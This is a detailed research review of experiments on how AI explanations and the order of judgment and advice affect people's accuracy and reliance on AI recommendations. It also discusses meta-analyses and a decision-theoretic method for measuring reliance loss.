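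Judging before seeing the advice had a clear overall benefit only in the two experiments where the advice seems to have included reasons. Cognitive forcing would produce this pattern, but so could the differences in tasks, participants and AI systems between these two experiments and the others. The experiments that varied both explanations and decision procedure don't clearly support the cognitive forcing account. ECG readers who had judged first gained only about 3 points when explanations appeared, and the student-dropout experiment found no significant interaction between the two factors on overreliance.

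A direct test of whether the rationale changes the order effect would expand Yan's experiment with two groups that receive recommendations with a plan but no rationale. Yan's order effect under misleading advice was 0.65 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.155. With new groups of the same size, the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.155 × √2 = 0.22, so the experiment would have 80% power only for an interaction of at least 0.61. It could therefore reliably detect a reduction in the order effect only if removing the rationale eliminated nearly all of it.

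Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Agudo and colleagues' headline result compares people without advice to people with it, and Kokje and colleagues' lower overreliance figure leaves out mistakes that the one-step figure includes. When these results are recalculated to match the other experiments, one apparent benefit of judging first becomes uncertain and the other becomes a disadvantage. Yan avoided both problems by comparing final answers after both groups had seen the advice and by counting every scenario.

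The AI's accuracy relative to the person's only partly explains how judging first affects accuracy. If judging first makes people follow the AI less, it should lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge. That fits the ECG study, where the AI was much more accurate than the readers and the two-step procedure did much worse. It also fits Yan's study, where the AI was right only half the time, about as often as the trainees without AI. But in the face-matching experiment, the AI was right for 92.5% of pairs and people's first answers were right for about 88%, yet answering first did no harm overall. In the knee study, radiologists and AI were about equally accurate, yet the two-step procedure did slightly worse on average.

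The share of wrong advice also doesn't predict whether judging first reduces overreliance. Judging first reduced overreliance in Yan's experiment, where half the advice was wrong, and the veterinary radiologists, who got wrong advice 6% of the time, also seem to have relied on it less after judging first. Overreliance rose in the dropout experiment, where about a quarter of the advice was wrong, and in the face-matching task, where 7.5% was. The share does affect whether a change in behaviour improves accuracy.

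The number of possible answers may matter more. In a yes/no task, anyone who is wrong on the same case as the AI gives the same answer, even without seeing its advice. People's first answers already matched the AI's wrong ones for 26% of face pairs and, by a rougher estimate, 40% of student files. Yan's trainees chose among 16 combinations of plan and rationale, so few would have picked the misleading one without the AI's advice. Judging first could therefore prevent much more copying in that task.

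It doesn't explain why overreliance rose in the other two tasks. In both, people who saw wrong advice along with the case gave the AI's answer only 2 to 4 percentage points more often than people who had not yet seen the advice. For people who saw it after answering, the difference was 12 to 16 points. Advice may be harder to ignore when it openly contradicts an answer people have already given. If so, the two-step procedure raises overreliance only among people who are willing to change their answers.

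Professionals often keep their first judgment when the AI disagrees. The veterinary radiologists changed their diagnosis in about 5% of disagreements, whereas the face-matching participants switched in 44%. The ECG specialists also gained far less than the residents from advice given after a first diagnosis. For people who rarely switch, judging before seeing the advice is close to working without AI. The physicians in Yin and colleagues' study, however, made good use of advice that contradicted them. Differences in training within one profession may matter little. In Yan's study, judging first helped undergraduates and master's students about equally when the advice was misleading (odds ratios 1.83 and 2.03).

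*The Devil's Advocate* attributes the physiatrists' losses on difficult cases to professional identity. Senior specialists whose standing depends on their independent judgment may resist AI advice that contradicts a judgment they have already made, because they take it as a challenge. That would explain why expertise sometimes makes the two-step procedure worse, but specialists might also resist the advice because they doubt that an AI can read a difficult video.

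## Experiments that change only the explanation

These experiments vary the explanation and keep the procedure the same for all participants. Most use a two-step procedure, so their results may not carry over to the one-step procedure.

### The same information in different formats

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* is by the same team as the student-dropout experiment and uses the same task. All 283 participants followed the two-step procedure. One group got no explanation. The other groups were shown how much each fact about the student had counted in the AI's prediction, through highlights in the table, a bar chart or written text.

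| Format | Participants | Time on the second decision, relative to no explanation | Odds of switching when the AI disagreed, relative to no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 74 | 1.9 times | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | 63 | 3.2 times | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 74 | 4.0 times | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) |

The group with highlights and the 72 people without explanations are the same size as the two-step groups in the dropout experiment, and the team describes a first round of data collection with the same four conditions. The participants are almost certainly the same people, so their results are not independent evidence.

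The large odds ratios are hard to interpret because the bar charts and texts came from a second round. The first round used fixed predictions and rule-based highlights. For the second, the team trained a real model, weakened it to match the first AI's accuracy, and calculated the explanations with SHAP. They also began excluding people who failed an attention check. The team did not randomly assign participants to rounds, and the two AIs may have been wrong about different students. Some of the apparent effect of text could therefore come from the new AI or the new participants.

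The odds ratio of 6.5 also applies only to people who had never used AI before. For people who had, the model implies a ratio of about 1.8. The published switch rates suggest that nearly four-fifths of participants had used AI before, so the 6.5 figure probably depends on about 16 people who read the texts and had not.

Across all four groups, people switched to the AI's answer in 42.9% of the cases where it contradicted them. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. This gap may not be due to the explanations, because the figures include people who saw none, and people may have been less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. People without AI experience who read the text explanations switched about as often when the AI was right (77%) as when it was wrong (73%). Those with AI experience who read them distinguished better between right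 and wrong advice, switching 51% and 37% of the time. With bar charts, however, experienced people switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). These subgroups are small, and the team only inspected their results visually.

### When people read explanations

Participants spent 54% as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on it.

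The team had not expected this. One explanation in the second round contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that went against both the student's record and the AI's prediction. The team meant it to catch careless participants, but 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check failed this one. Most of them can't have been careless about the task itself. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people decide easy cases quickly.

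The 87% is weaker evidence about reading than it seems, because it comes from the easiest student in the set, for whom everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed. The team never hid an instruction in a case where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, so the test can't show whether people read more carefully in such cases. Some people may also have read the instruction and ignored it, since obeying meant giving an answer they knew to be wrong.

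The decision times are better evidence that people read explanations mainly when the AI disagrees with them. The analysis adjusted for the student and for how long the first decision took, which matters because harder cases probably produce more disagreement and also take longer. The pattern also fits the cost-benefit account, because an explanation is unlikely to change your decision if you already agree with the AI's answer.

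The team expects the same pattern in one-step procedures if people can form an opinion at a glance. That seems reasonable for a short table of grades, but someone given a long medical record might have no opinion for the AI to contradict, and might read the explanation before the record.

Time on a page is a crude measure of reading, though. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated charts that explained AI predictions, with or without written explanations from a language model. Among 128 people, the text raised the median time per page from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, which could be chance. In a second sample of 63 people, it raised the median by 80% to 158%, depending on the scenario. The recorded time included entering ratings and looking at other browser tabs, so the researchers had decided in advance not to treat it as a measure of mental effort.

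*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking test in which the AI's advice appeared alongside the shift plan. Explanations drew people's gaze towards the advice and away from the plan, without reliably changing how long they looked overall. The researchers suggest that people had less need to check the plan themselves. People may also have checked it less than they should have.

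If anchoring works as described earlier, this shift in attention should do less harm in a two-step procedure, where the person has already studied the case. Testing this would require eye tracking under both procedures.

Explanations can also direct attention back to the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes a chest X-ray interface with "evidence cards" that let people check the AI's recommendation against the image. The researchers conclude that this kind of explanation encourages people to look at the original image again, but that final answers alone may not show whether they did so.

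### Good and bad reasons for prescriptions

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in China to choose drugs for 15 patients using a two-step procedure. For each patient, the students first divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one. They then predicted how much more certain the AI would make them, saw its advice and divided the points again. They earned more money for more accurate answers.

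GPT-4o supplied the advice and was correct about 73% of the time, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions without help. The experiment varied whether the advice included written medical reasoning and, independently, whether it named one drug or gave probabilities for two. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
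|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Both formats together | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right (95% interval 4.9 to 7.7) and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong (1.8 to 8.0). Because the AI was usually right, the net gain was 3.3 points. Students with explanations averaged about 71%, slightly less than if they had always put all their points on the AI's first choice.

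Khanna and colleagues also conclude that showing probabilities makes misleading explanations more harmful. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced performance by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without them, and only the larger reduction was significant. But the difference between the two is 3.5 points with a standard error of about 3.2, which is little evidence that showing probabilities increases the harm. They tested the interaction on a related measure, how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change in beliefs, but with wrong advice it reached only p < 0.10.

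The students' first judgments show where the explanations had their effect:

| First judgment | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations made students about 14 percentage points more likely to choose the AI's answer when it differed from their own, whether or not the AI was right. This raised overall accuracy because, in those disagreements, the AI was right more often than the student. The averages imply that the AI was right and the student wrong in about 29 of every 100 cases, and the reverse in about 8. Explanations therefore added about 4 points to overall accuracy in the first situation and took away about 1 in the second.

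Persuasion would produce this result, and making a careful, paid first judgment did not prevent it. The experiment can't show whether the first judgment weakened or strengthened the persuasion, because every student made one.

The team also claims that explanations make people worse at telling good advice from bad, but this claim has less support. Explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. However, that comparison combines cases where the AI contradicted the student with cases where it agreed, in proportions that may differ between right and wrong advice. When the AI contradicted the student, explanations increased the size of revisions by nearly the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.

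Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points for the same 257 students. Those effects would give a net gain of 1.9 points, but this version reports 3.2, so the 6.3-point gain is probably correct. This version also attributes almost the same pair of 14-point effects to students who were initially uncertain, rather than to those who were initially wrong or right. In both versions, explanations help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. The breakdown by first judgment is less certain until someone checks it against the raw data.

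### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

People often have information that the AI lacks, such as an impression from an interview. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this with 752 online participants who acted as hiring managers. The study used a two-step procedure throughout. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI didn't have. This rating had the most weight in the formula that set the right answers.

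One group saw only the AI's recommendation, another saw a paragraph of its reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement rate, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

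Visible reasoning raised agreement by about 4 points when people knew more than the AI, and the length of the reasoning made no clear difference. Participants had less opportunity to skip the reasoning than those in the dropout task, because it appeared word by word and they could not answer until it had finished. The group without reasoning saw a loading animation and waited as long as the group with brief reasoning, so the wait alone doesn't explain the higher agreement.

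Chen and colleagues use "trust" to mean the agreement rate. They asked about trust in AI only before the task, so the experiment shows that reasoning increased reliance but not that it increased reported trust.

The smaller rise in accuracy suggests that people who saw reasoning made less use of what only they knew. But some of the shortfall may reflect a higher starting point, because the team also reports that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people had the same information as the AI. The agreement rates are also ambiguous. People who had read the AI's reasoning about earlier candidates may have learned to judge as it did, so their first answers may already have matched its advice more often. Comparing the groups' first answers would show how much of the increase in agreement came from persuasion.

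Chen and colleagues argue that asking for a decision before showing the advice rules out anchoring. This order probably did keep the advice about a candidate from shaping the first judgment of that candidate. The loss might well be larger in a one-step procedure, where a manager could read the AI's reasons before thinking about personality fit. A group that saw everything at once would have tested this directly.

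### Harmful changes of mind

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, counted how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Like the switch rate, this can be measured only in a two-step procedure. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The team altered some of the inputs to an accurate model so that half its advice was wrong. About half the participants also saw SHAP weights for the car's features.

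On average, people made 1.0 harmful changes of mind and 0.6 helpful ones, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 out of 12. The correlation between seeing explanations and the number of harmful changes was only 0.105, or about 0.3 more harmful changes per person (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.7). The randomised comparison therefore doesn't establish that explanations caused harmful changes, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable effect either.

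Matschak and colleagues found that people who saw explanations considered the AI more transparent. People who considered it more transparent also thought it was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and each of these judgments was associated with making more harmful changes. Among people who thought the AI was equally competent and responsible, those who considered it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. The researchers conclude from these results that explanations have two opposing effects.

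Random assignment supports only the first link in this chain. The other links are correlations with a questionnaire that people filled in after the task, so causation could run the other way. Someone who has just changed several answers to match the AI's has good reason to agree that the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation".

Among other safeguards, the team recommends having users record their own judgment before they see an explanation. But the experiment did not test whether this works, because every group gave a first answer.

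### Explanations in a one-step procedure

The one-step experiment on used cars by Mishra and colleagues had four groups because it crossed two factors: written explanations, and separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. Everyone had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, followed by how often people accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice.

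| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% (68%, 44%) | 63.9% (72%, 40%) |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% (72%, 36%) | 66.9% (77%, 35%) |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (one-sided p = 0.025). People accepted correct advice more often when they saw explanations (74.6% versus 69.9% without them). They also rejected wrong advice slightly less often (37.7% versus 40.0%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

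Explanations and separate verdicts did not interact significantly. Explanations added 2.1 points without separate verdicts and 3.8 points with them, a difference of 1.7 points with a standard error of about 3. The comparison is partly confounded because people who saw separate verdicts got an explanation for each one as well as for the overall verdict. The interaction concerns how much detail the AI provides, so it doesn't show whether explanations interact with the order in which people make a judgment and receive advice.

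The separate verdicts were themselves persuasive, but only when they agreed. In those cases, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 38% to 25%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The team had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no indication that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model and were not independent opinions. The experiment didn't record whether people looked at the verdicts, and some may not have.

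### Which effects recur

Written reasons increased reliance in both the prescription and hiring experiments, even though everyone had already given a first answer. The texts in the dropout task seem to have done the same, although that comparison was not randomised. Explanations also raised overreliance by 10 points in the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, which was two-step as well. The evidence that feature weights increase reliance is weaker. Neither the highlights in the dropout task nor the SHAP weights for used cars had a clear effect on changes of mind. Bar charts of feature weights did, but again only in a comparison between rounds.

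| Effect of explanations | Two-step evidence | One-step comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More acceptance of right advice | Clear for prescriptions | Similar effect for used cars |
| More acceptance of wrong advice | Clear for prescriptions, unclear for car prices | Unclear for used cars |
| Less use of what only the person knows | Likely in hiring | None |
| Less reading when the AI agrees | Clear in the dropout task | None |
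| More harmful changes of mind | Clear for prescriptions, unclear for car prices | Impossible to measure directly |

The prescription and used-car experiments offer the closest comparison between procedures. In both, a language model wrote the reasons and the AI was right about three-quarters of the time. When the advice was right, explanations raised accuracy by 6 points in the two-step experiment and 5 in the one-step experiment. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 5 points and 2 points, respectively. The 95% interval for the 2-point loss runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 4, so the true loss could be the same as in the two-step experiment. Even a clear difference could have come from the participants (medical students versus car buyers) or the task (five drugs versus a yes/no question) rather than the procedure.

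Explanations raised reported trust by about 0.2 standard deviations in both the car-price experiment, which used a two-step procedure, and the two-step half of the dropout experiment, though neither increase was significant on its own. In the one-step half of the dropout experiment, explanations lowered trust by about the same amount. Only the dropout experiment measured this effect under both procedures, so the case for a joint effect on trust still depends on that experiment's borderline interaction between explanation and procedure.

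The prescription experiment would be worth extending because its explanations had clear effects in both directions. If Khanna and colleagues recruited another 257 students and showed them the advice immediately, and the new results were about as precise as the old ones, the experiment would have 80% power to detect a difference between procedures of about 2.9 points on right advice, less than half of the 6.3-point gain. On wrong advice, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 6.2 points or more. If explanations did no harm in the one-step procedure, the true difference would be about 4.9 points, which the experiment would detect only about 60% of the time.

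## Pooled results and re-analyses

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and can compare the averages for different types of experiment. Three recent ones cover how well people perform with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explanations from explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks. The newest, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents found its papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers.

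All three express results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation among people, with a correction for small samples. They also report I², the percentage of variation between results that is not due to sampling error. None pools reported trust.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Results pooled | Average g (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
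| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI vs. person alone | 370, from 106 experiments | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| | Person with AI vs. the better of the two alone | The same 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI vs. person alone | 1,955, from 451 experiments | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 93% |
| | Person with AI vs. the better of the two alone | 171, from 54 experiments | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 94% |
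| Haag, 2026 | Explained advice vs. no AI | 38, with 4,589 participants | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| | Explained advice vs. unexplained advice | 68, with 7,706 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

AI advice usually helps people, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. These averages predict little about any particular system. In the 2024 analysis, the true effects relative to the better of the two averaged −0.23, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve, about 40% are positive.

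### The average effect of explanations

Haag's comparison of explained with unexplained advice is the most direct evidence. Its average effect of 0.09 standard deviations equals about 1 percentage point if people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points. Even this may be too high, because the effect averaged 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, which Haag set out to extend, found a similarly small, non-significant effect.

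The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show which features influenced the AI's answer, 0.07 for similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

Removing five outlying results reduced I² from 50% to 15% and left the average at 0.10. The lower I² might suggest that no feature of the experiments, including the procedure, changes the effect of explanations much, but the five outliers could be the results where such a feature mattered. Accuracy can also change little when reliance changes a lot, because the effects of those changes partly cancel out, as in the prescription experiment.

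In the 2024 analysis, the gain over people working alone averaged 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers may want to focus less on explanations. If the two averages were independent, the interval for their difference (with explanations minus without) would run from about −0.20 to 0.14. That range includes Haag's 0.09, so the two analyses don't conflict, and the earlier one doesn't rule out a small benefit from explanations.

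In the 2026 analysis, by contrast, people gained significantly more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This is limited evidence that explanations help, because the gain is measured against people working without AI and so includes any benefit from the AI itself. The gain was larger where the AI alone beat people alone, and the AI's advantage was greater in decision tasks than in creative ones. If explanations are also more common in decision tasks, AI with explanations would show larger gains even if nobody read them. Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory, did not correct for multiple comparisons, and warn that separate tests cannot isolate the effects of features that overlap across studies.

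### What the analyses include about procedure

None of the three meta-analyses tested whether the effect of explanations depends on the order of judgment and advice. Haag tested only risk of bias and type of explanation as moderators. The 2024 analysis tested many more, including the type of task, the type of AI, the participants' expertise, and whether the AI showed its confidence. The only one that concerned procedure was division of labour, in which the designers assigned parts of the task to the person or the AI in advance, and only four of the 370 results involved it. In one of those experiments, the AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and the person classified the rest. The 2026 analysis found better results with division of labour, but dividing a task is different from asking people to answer before they see the AI's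 advice.

Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately. They suspect that some moderators interact, but had too few studies to test this. If the 106 experiments were spread evenly over the four combinations of explanation and procedure, with one combination per experiment, the variation between experiments would give the interaction a standard error of about 0.2. The interaction would then have to be at least 0.56 to be detected with 80% power, which is about six times Haag's average effect of explanations.

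Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) came closest to a joint test of explanations and decision procedure in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers and recorded which experiments told participants the right answer after each case. With explanations, the combined performance of human and AI, relative to the better of the two alone, averaged −0.31 without this feedback and 0.30 with it. The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

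This is plausible, but only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and no experiment varied it. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. The interaction is also uncertain. Among results with explanations, the data favoured an effect of feedback by a factor of 21. Among results without explanations, they favoured no effect by a factor of less than two, which is too weak to rule one out. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adding one of the original moderators, and the effects kept the same direction. This makes any one of those moderators a less likely explanation, but several acting together, or unrecorded differences, could still explain the effects.

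### How differences between studies can imitate an interaction

A future meta-analysis could compare the average effect of explanations in experiments that used a one-step procedure with the average effect in those that used a two-step procedure. Researchers randomly assign participants to explanations, but experiments are not randomly assigned to procedures, so the two groups could differ in other ways. For example, a study of overreliance might use an AI that makes many mistakes and ask participants for their own answers first in order to measure switching, while a test of a finished product might use an accurate AI and show its advice immediately.

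Suppose explanations make people follow the AI more often, which raises their accuracy by 4 points when the AI is better than they are and lowers it by 2 points when it is worse. Suppose also that the decision procedure doesn't change either effect. The table shows 40 invented experiments.

| | AI better than people | AI worse than people | Average effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step procedure | +4 points (16 experiments) | −2 points (4 experiments) | +2.8 points |
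| Two-step procedure | +4 points (4 experiments) | −2 points (16 experiments) | −0.8 points |

The averages suggest an interaction of −3.6 points, although the true interaction is zero. Adding more experiments in the same proportions would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The imbalance could also hide a real interaction. If asking for a first answer raised the effect of explanations by 3.6 points, both averages would be +2.8 and the procedure would seem not to matter.

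An analyst who knew each AI's accuracy could compare the procedures within each column. But Haag could not test accuracy as a moderator, because most studies didn't report the necessary measures or varied too little. Experiments also differ in their tasks, participants, types of explanation and use of feedback, and dividing them by all of these would leave some combinations with no experiments.

Even a much smaller imbalance would be misleading. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI performed on average 0.46 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse when the AI was better, a gap of one standard deviation. If the AI was better in 60% of the results in three cells and 70% in the fourth, that difference alone would create an apparent interaction of 0.10, as large as the effect of explanations in Haag's analysis.

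Pooling interaction effects from factorial experiments would avoid the problem, since each experiment holds its task and AI constant. But few experiments cross explanation with decision procedure, and these measure different outcomes.

### Relying too much and relying on the wrong advice

Re-analysing the raw data from a single experiment also avoids comparisons between studies. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* sets out a method for finding why people do worse with AI advice than they could. The method distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

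In the student-support example, the officer's first answers were right in 74 of 100 files and the AI's in 80. The two agreed in 70 files and were right in 62 of those, so the officer has a real choice only in the other 30. Suppose these 30 files are of two recognisable kinds. In 15, the student has failed several exams, and the AI is right in 14. In the other 15, the student has missed a tuition payment, and the AI is right in only 4.

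| | How the 30 disagreements are settled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow whichever of the two is better overall, here the AI | 80% |
| The officer | Follow the AI in 12 files, not always the right ones | 82% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Follow the AI in 12 files, chosen as well as possible | 84.4% |
| Rational benchmark | Follow the AI in the exam files and the first answer in the payment files | 87% |

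The rational benchmark is the highest number of correct decisions a person could expect to make using the file, both answers, and knowledge of how often each is right in files of that kind. It doesn't assume the person knows the right answer in any particular file. Here the benchmark is 62 + 14 + 11 = 87.

The mis-reliant benchmark keeps the officer's total of 12 switches but moves them all to exam files, where the AI would be right 11.2 times on average. The officer's first answer would be right an average of 0.2 times in the three remaining exam files and 11 times in the payment files. Adding the 62 files on which both the officer and the AI were right gives an average of 84.4 correct decisions.

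Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the most that the pair could gain over the baseline, which is 7 points:

reliance loss = (87 − 84.4) / 7 = 0.37

discrimination loss = (84.4 − 82) / 7 = 0.34

The officer loses 2.6 points by following the AI too rarely and 2.4 points by following it in the wrong files. In the disagreements, the officer followed the AI 12 times when the ideal was 15, so under this definition the officer relies on it too little. The officer's 50% overreliance is consistent with this, because it mostly reflects mistakes the officer made before seeing the advice.

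### What the re-analyses found

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. They used either a one-step procedure or a two-step procedure, in which they answered before seeing the advice. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the re-analysis, the two-step group had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without making them better at choosing which advice to follow.

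This result is tentative. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the calculation with a more cautious benchmark and write that the one-step group did better on reliance loss, although they also write that the appendix confirms all their conclusions. Also, members of the one-step group gave no first answers, so the calculation has to estimate what they would have decided alone.

They also re-analysed an experiment on explanations in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused only a small loss in performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

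### Applying the method to a 2×2 experiment

An experiment that varied both explanations and the decision procedure would let researchers calculate a separate interaction for each kind of loss. Suppose explanations have no effect in the one-step procedure, but in the two-step procedure they reduce discrimination loss by 3 points and increase reliance loss by 3 points. Accuracy would show no interaction, even though explanations affect people differently in the two procedures. The two losses also call for different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall might reduce reliance loss, while reducing discrimination loss requires helping them recognise the cases it gets wrong.

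The same rational benchmark could apply to all four cells. Guo and colleagues reason that an explanation would not change a fully rational person's decision, because it is derived from the case and the AI's advice and so adds no information. Changing the order of the steps adds none either.

The one-step cells would still lack first answers, and a separate group working without AI would provide only averages. Researchers could instead have everyone judge the files alone in an earlier session, as in Guo and colleagues' illustration of the method. People in the one-step cells would then already have an opinion about each file, which the one-step procedure is supposed to avoid.

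The benchmark also requires enough similar cases to estimate how often the person and the AI are right. Treating every case as unique amounts to assuming that a rational person knows all the right answers. In the officer's example, this would raise the benchmark from 87% to 92%, the reliance loss from 2.6 to 6 points, and the discrimination loss from 2.4 to 4 points. Guo and colleagues use this generous benchmark for their main results and group similar cases for the more cautious one. The dropout experiment had too few files to group usefully.
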